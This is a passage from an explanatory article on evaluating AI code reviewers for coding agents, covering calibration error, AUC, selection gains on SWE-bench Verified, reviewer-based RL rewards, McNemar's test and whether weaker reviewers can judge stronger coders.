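Here n_m is the number of patches in bin m and n is the total. Suppose we use two bins, split at 0.5. P's upper bin has an average score of 0.80, and three of its four patches pass, so the gap is 0.05. Its lower bin has an average score of 0.20, and one of its four patches passes, so the gap is again 0.05. P's calibration error is therefore 0.05. Q's upper bin has seven patches with an average score of 0.79, but only four pass, so the gap is 0.21. Its lower bin has one patch and a gap of 0.30. Q's calibration error is the weighted average of these two gaps, 0.225.

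The difference matters to a developer who accepts every patch that scores at least 0.5. Using P, the developer would accept three of the four passing patches and one failing patch. Using Q, they would accept all four passing patches but also three of the failing ones.

Eight patches are far too few to estimate calibration reliably. With ten bins, almost every patch has a bin to itself, and P's calibration error rises to 0.25 even though its scores haven't changed. Shum and colleagues also use ten bins, but with 16,000 trajectories.

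Neither metric is enough by itself. A reviewer that gave all eight patches a score of 0.5 would have a calibration error of zero and an AUC of 0.5, and it would be useless. AUC over all patches also rewards a reviewer for telling easy bugs from hard ones. Calculating AUC for each bug separately and then averaging avoids this, and gives 0.88 for P and 0.75 for Q.

### Two reviewers with the same selection gain

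The two early reviewers that Shum and colleagues compared are a real case much like P and Q. Their selection gains were nearly equal (4.7 and 4.5 points) despite the gap of 0.095 in AUC, and the better one had about a third of the other's calibration error. The researchers used each reviewer to provide rewards for training a coder with RL. The coder improved steadily with the better reviewer, but with the other, training became unstable and eventually collapsed.

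Selection depends only on which patch gets the highest score, while RL uses the score of every attempt. Q gives a failing patch 0.90 and a passing patch for the same bug 0.75. This doesn't affect which patch Q selects, but in RL it would push the coder towards the failing patch. The weaker reviewer had the same problem on eight randomly chosen tasks, where it often gave low scores to successful trajectories and high scores to failed ones.

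The weaker reviewer was worse at both ranking and calibration, so the experiment doesn't show which caused the collapse. Shum and colleagues argue that both matter, and that calibrated scores leave the coder's average update unbiased. The second claim can't be true in general, because a reviewer that gave every attempt the coder's average success rate would be perfectly calibrated, but the coder would learn nothing from it. In methods like GRPO, which subtract the group's average reward, a reviewer that overrated every attempt by 0.2 would have the same effect as a calibrated one. Poor ranking within each task is therefore the more likely cause.

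### The finished reviewer in selection and RL

The table compares Shum and colleagues' final reviewer with other ways of choosing among the same 32 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task. Choosing with the reviewer solves 52 more tasks than a single attempt for Qwen3-Coder-Flash and 38 more for Qwen3-Coder-Max. The last two columns are for Max.

| Selector | Flash, Best@32 | Max, Best@32 | AUC | Calibration error |
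|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 51.6% | 67.0% | – | – |
| Agentless, generated tests | 52.6% | 65.0% | – | – |
| DeepSWE, generated tests | 54.6% | 67.6% | – | – |
| SWE-Gym verifier | 51.2% | 65.4% | 0.752 | 0.283 |
| DeepSWE reviewer | 53.2% | 66.2% | 0.740 | 0.139 |
| Shum and colleagues | 62.0% | 74.6% | 0.768 | 0.047 |

The three reviewers have similar AUCs for Max, but their selection results differ by up to nine points. Context length probably explains part of this difference, since the DeepSWE reviewer accepts only 76,000 tokens and the SWE-Gym verifier even fewer.

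For RL, the researchers added the reviewer's score s, between 0 and 1, to a reward based on tests:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + s & \text{if the patch passes} \\ s & \text{if it fails} \\ s - 0.5 & \text{if the attempt is unfinished} \end{cases}$$

A passing attempt scores at least 1 and a failing one at most 1, so the reviewer can't rank a failing attempt above a passing one. It affects the ranking only among attempts with the same test result, which helps most when every attempt at a task fails.

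A 30-billion-parameter coder trained with this combined reward solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt, compared with 51.8% when the reward came from tests alone. On four other benchmarks, it scored 1.5 to 2.5 points higher than the coder trained on tests alone. A coder trained only on the reviewer's scores did about as well on those four as one trained on tests, which is encouraging for tasks that have no tests. But rewards from a reviewer trained on just 5,000 trajectories harmed the coder, leaving it 8 to 15 points behind the one trained on tests, even though Shum and colleagues describe that reviewer as comparable at selecting solutions.

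A team that uses the reviewer only to select patches can rely mainly on Best@k. If the reviewer will also reject patches or supply rewards, the team has to check AUC and calibration too.

### New repositories and newer coders

The results of the checks above hold only for the kind of work in the test set. A team should repeat the checks on repositories outside the training data and on solutions from the coder it currently uses. The SWE-Gym verifier, for example, performed poorly with newer coders.

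Shum and colleagues also tested their reviewer on OpenHands-LM-32B, a coder whose trajectories it had not been trained on. The reviewer chose a correct patch on 48.8% of tasks, compared with 44.6% for the next best selector. Its calibration error was 0.080 on this coder and about 0.05 on the two Qwen coders. A new coder usually has a different success rate, so a team should expect to recalibrate the scores even if the reviewer still ranks patches well.

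### Is the difference larger than chance?

Two reviewers that choose from the same candidates will agree on most problems, so only the problems where one succeeds and the other fails can show which is better. McNemar's test uses just these problems. If the first reviewer alone succeeds on b of them and the second alone on c, the difference is significant at the 5% level when

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} > 3.84$$

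Suppose the first reviewer solves 15 more tasks than the second out of 500, a difference of three percentage points. If the first solves 30 tasks that the second misses, and the second solves 15 that the first misses, McNemar's statistic is 225/45 = 5.0, which is significant. If those counts are 80 and 65, it is 225/145 = 1.6, and the difference could easily be chance. Overall success rates can't distinguish these cases, so a team needs to record each reviewer's result on every task.

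Shum and colleagues' RL gain, from 51.8% to 54.8%, also amounts to 15 tasks. It would be statistically significant only if the two coders differed on fewer than about 59 tasks, and coders from separate training runs may well differ on more. Even a significant gain could be due to chance variation between training runs, because the test accounts only for the choice of tasks.

Trajectories from the same task resemble each other, so 16,000 trajectories from 500 tasks carry much less information than 16,000 independent ones. To estimate the uncertainty of an AUC, a team should resample whole tasks, not individual trajectories.

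### Which tests predict selection

Selection experiments take many samples, so a test that needs less compute would be useful if it could predict their results. Venkatkrishna and colleagues ran a selection experiment on 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems with 21 reviewers, seven at each of three sizes, and checked whether four measures that need less compute ranked the reviewers in the same order as the experiment did. Two measures came from their own lists of two to five programs. One was how often a reviewer picks the correct program, and the other was how well it ranks the whole list. The remaining two were overall scores on outside benchmarks of paired answers.

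Thirty-seven pairs of reviewers had significantly different selection results under McNemar's test, presumably out of the 63 possible pairs of same-size reviewers. The table shows how many of the 37 pairs each measure ranked correctly.

| Measure | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Ranking the whole list | 37 of 37 |
| Picking the correct program from a list | 35 of 37 |
| RM-Bench (chat, maths, code and safety) | 34 of 37 |
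| The *Themis* benchmark | 29 of 37 |

The *Themis* benchmark did worse, at 26 of 37, when limited to its questions about correctness. Many of its pairs come from code commits, while these reviewers were trained on competition problems. A team should therefore prefer a test that takes little compute and resembles the real task, with several candidates by the same coder in each list.

The evidence for more detailed conclusions is weak because all the selection results fall in a narrow range. Random choice scores 15.6%, the reviewers score 16.6% to 24.8%, and a perfect selector scores 26.2%. The coder never solved 779 of the problems, so they can't distinguish between reviewers. Each reviewer's 95% confidence interval is about 2.2 to 2.6 points either way, wide enough to cover most of the differences between reviewers of the same size. The rank correlations are also unstable. The correlation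 between accuracy at picking the correct program and selection score was 0.52 at 1.5 billion parameters and 0.90 at 7 billion, but each figure comes from only seven reviewers.

The researchers' own measures beat RM-Bench by only one to three pairs. The result supports using list-based tests, but it doesn't show that ranking predicts better than picking.

### Can a weaker reviewer judge a stronger coder?

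The best coding models are often stronger than any model a team can afford to train as a reviewer. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested six reviewers on 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 at SWE-bench tasks. The reviewers ranged from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to GPT-4.1, and none had special training for the job. Each could accept a patch, reject it or answer "uncertain", and the majority of five votes decided.

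Of the 154 attempts, 101 failed the official tests, and 76 of those patches were missing something they needed. In one example, Django should reject any value other than True or False for a certain database query. GPT-5.4 added a check that the value is in the list (True, False), along with a test. The patch looks right but still accepts the number 1, because Python treats 1 as equal to True. The Llama reviewer, shown only the patch and the bug report, accepted the patch in all five votes.

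The researchers used 32 attempts to choose how to present the evidence and kept the other 122 for the main test. They compared two kinds of evidence. The first consisted of organised notes on the patch, its requirements and possible risks, which nobody had checked by running code. The second included the results of the official tests.

| Reviewer | Notes: faulty rejected | Notes: correct rejected | Test results: faulty rejected | Test results: correct rejected |
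|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder, 32B | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS, 120B | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3, 235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

Given only the notes, every reviewer rejected correct patches almost as often as faulty ones, so none could reliably tell them apart. Larger reviewers were not consistently better.

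The near-perfect results with official tests are less impressive because the same tests supplied the labels, so the reviewer only had to repeat whether the tests had passed or failed. Guo and colleagues call this an upper bound and say that it isn't available in real use. More surprisingly, some models still got it wrong. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model rejected nearly half of the correct patches. Of the 198 mistaken rejections the researchers examined from this model, 173 contradicted the evidence quoted in them, for example by citing a passed test as a failure. If a test result settles whether a patch is correct, a simple program should apply it, not a model.

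Guo and colleagues also built a version that needs no official tests. It rejects empty patches and patches that cause errors a static check can find. Gemini 2.5 Pro then writes a test for the bug, and the system keeps the test only if the original code fails it. The system accepts a patch if the patched code passes this test and rejects it otherwise. The Llama model judges the patches that these steps don't decide.

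On 121 GPT-5.4 attempts, this system rejected 76% of the faulty patches but also 66% of the correct ones. It reached a decision on 89% of attempts, and 33% of those decisions were wrong. Only 26% of all the patches were correct, so rejecting every patch would have been wrong less often. The published rates imply that the system accepted 19 patches, of which only 4 (21%) were correct, a slightly lower share than among all the patches. It did better on 59 attempts by Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 3 of the 6 patches it accepted were correct, but these numbers are very small.

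The generated tests were more useful for rejecting patches than for accepting them. Of the patches that failed their generated test, 82% were faulty, but only 30% of those that passed were correct. The Llama model, which judged 85 of the 121 attempts, made 19 of the 21 mistaken rejections.

Letting a reviewer run code may help. GPT-4.1, with tools for reading, searching and running code, reviewed 40 attempts by GPT-5.4, and 36% of its decisions were wrong, compared with 46% for the system above on the same 40 attempts. However, GPT-4.1 reached a decision on only 55% of the attempts and used at least 58 times as many prompt tokens.

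Results for trained reviewers are more encouraging. Shum and colleagues' reviewer improved the results of Qwen3-Coder-Max, even though a coder built on the reviewer's base model was much weaker than Max even after RL. The best reviewer in Venkatkrishna and colleagues' study lost only about four points when it judged programs by larger coders. Training on execution labels probably explains part of the difference from the untrained reviewers. Selection is also an easier task, because the reviewer only has to find the best of several attempts, while the reviewers of GPT-5.4's code had to accept or reject a single patch.

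A weaker reviewer can help a stronger coder, but a team shouldn't assume that it will. A team without labelled attempts by the stronger coder should work on tests that can expose faults before paying for a larger reviewer.

### How much room is left on SWE-bench Verified

Most of the repository results so far come from SWE-bench Verified, which the strongest coding models have nearly solved. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard that runs nearly all models with the same simple agent, put Claude Opus 5 first on 1 September 2026 with 97.0%, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro with 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 96.2%. Developers report similar figures, such as the 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 listed in a June table by R&D World (2026). Vals AI no longer runs new models on the benchmark because the scores are so close to the maximum.

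At 97.0%, even a perfect selector could gain at most 15 tasks. Under an exact version of McNemar's test, which suits such small numbers, the smallest significant gain would be six extra solved tasks with no losses. Some of the 15 may also have faulty tests, and a reviewer could gain those tasks only by guessing what the tests check for. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) gave flawed tests and leaks into training data as reasons to drop the benchmark.

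The benchmark can still show which reviewers are better when the coder is weaker, such as GPT-OSS-120B, which scores 33.6%. But paying for a stronger coder may be better than paying for a reviewer. According to Vals AI, GPT-5.6 Luna solves 93.0% of the tasks in one attempt, for about $0.04 per task. Qwen3-Coder-Max reached 74.6% with 32 attempts and a trained reviewer. The two models used different agents, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 18 points.

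Harder benchmarks leave more room for selection. On SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommends instead, the best score in the R&D World table is 80.3%. The top scores in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) are 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The FrontierCode scores are averages on a weighted list of criteria, and a patch that misses an essential criterion gets zero, so they aren't shares of tasks solved. A team could still test a reviewer on FrontierCode by comparing the average score of the patches the reviewer picks with the averages for a random patch and for the best patch in each batch.
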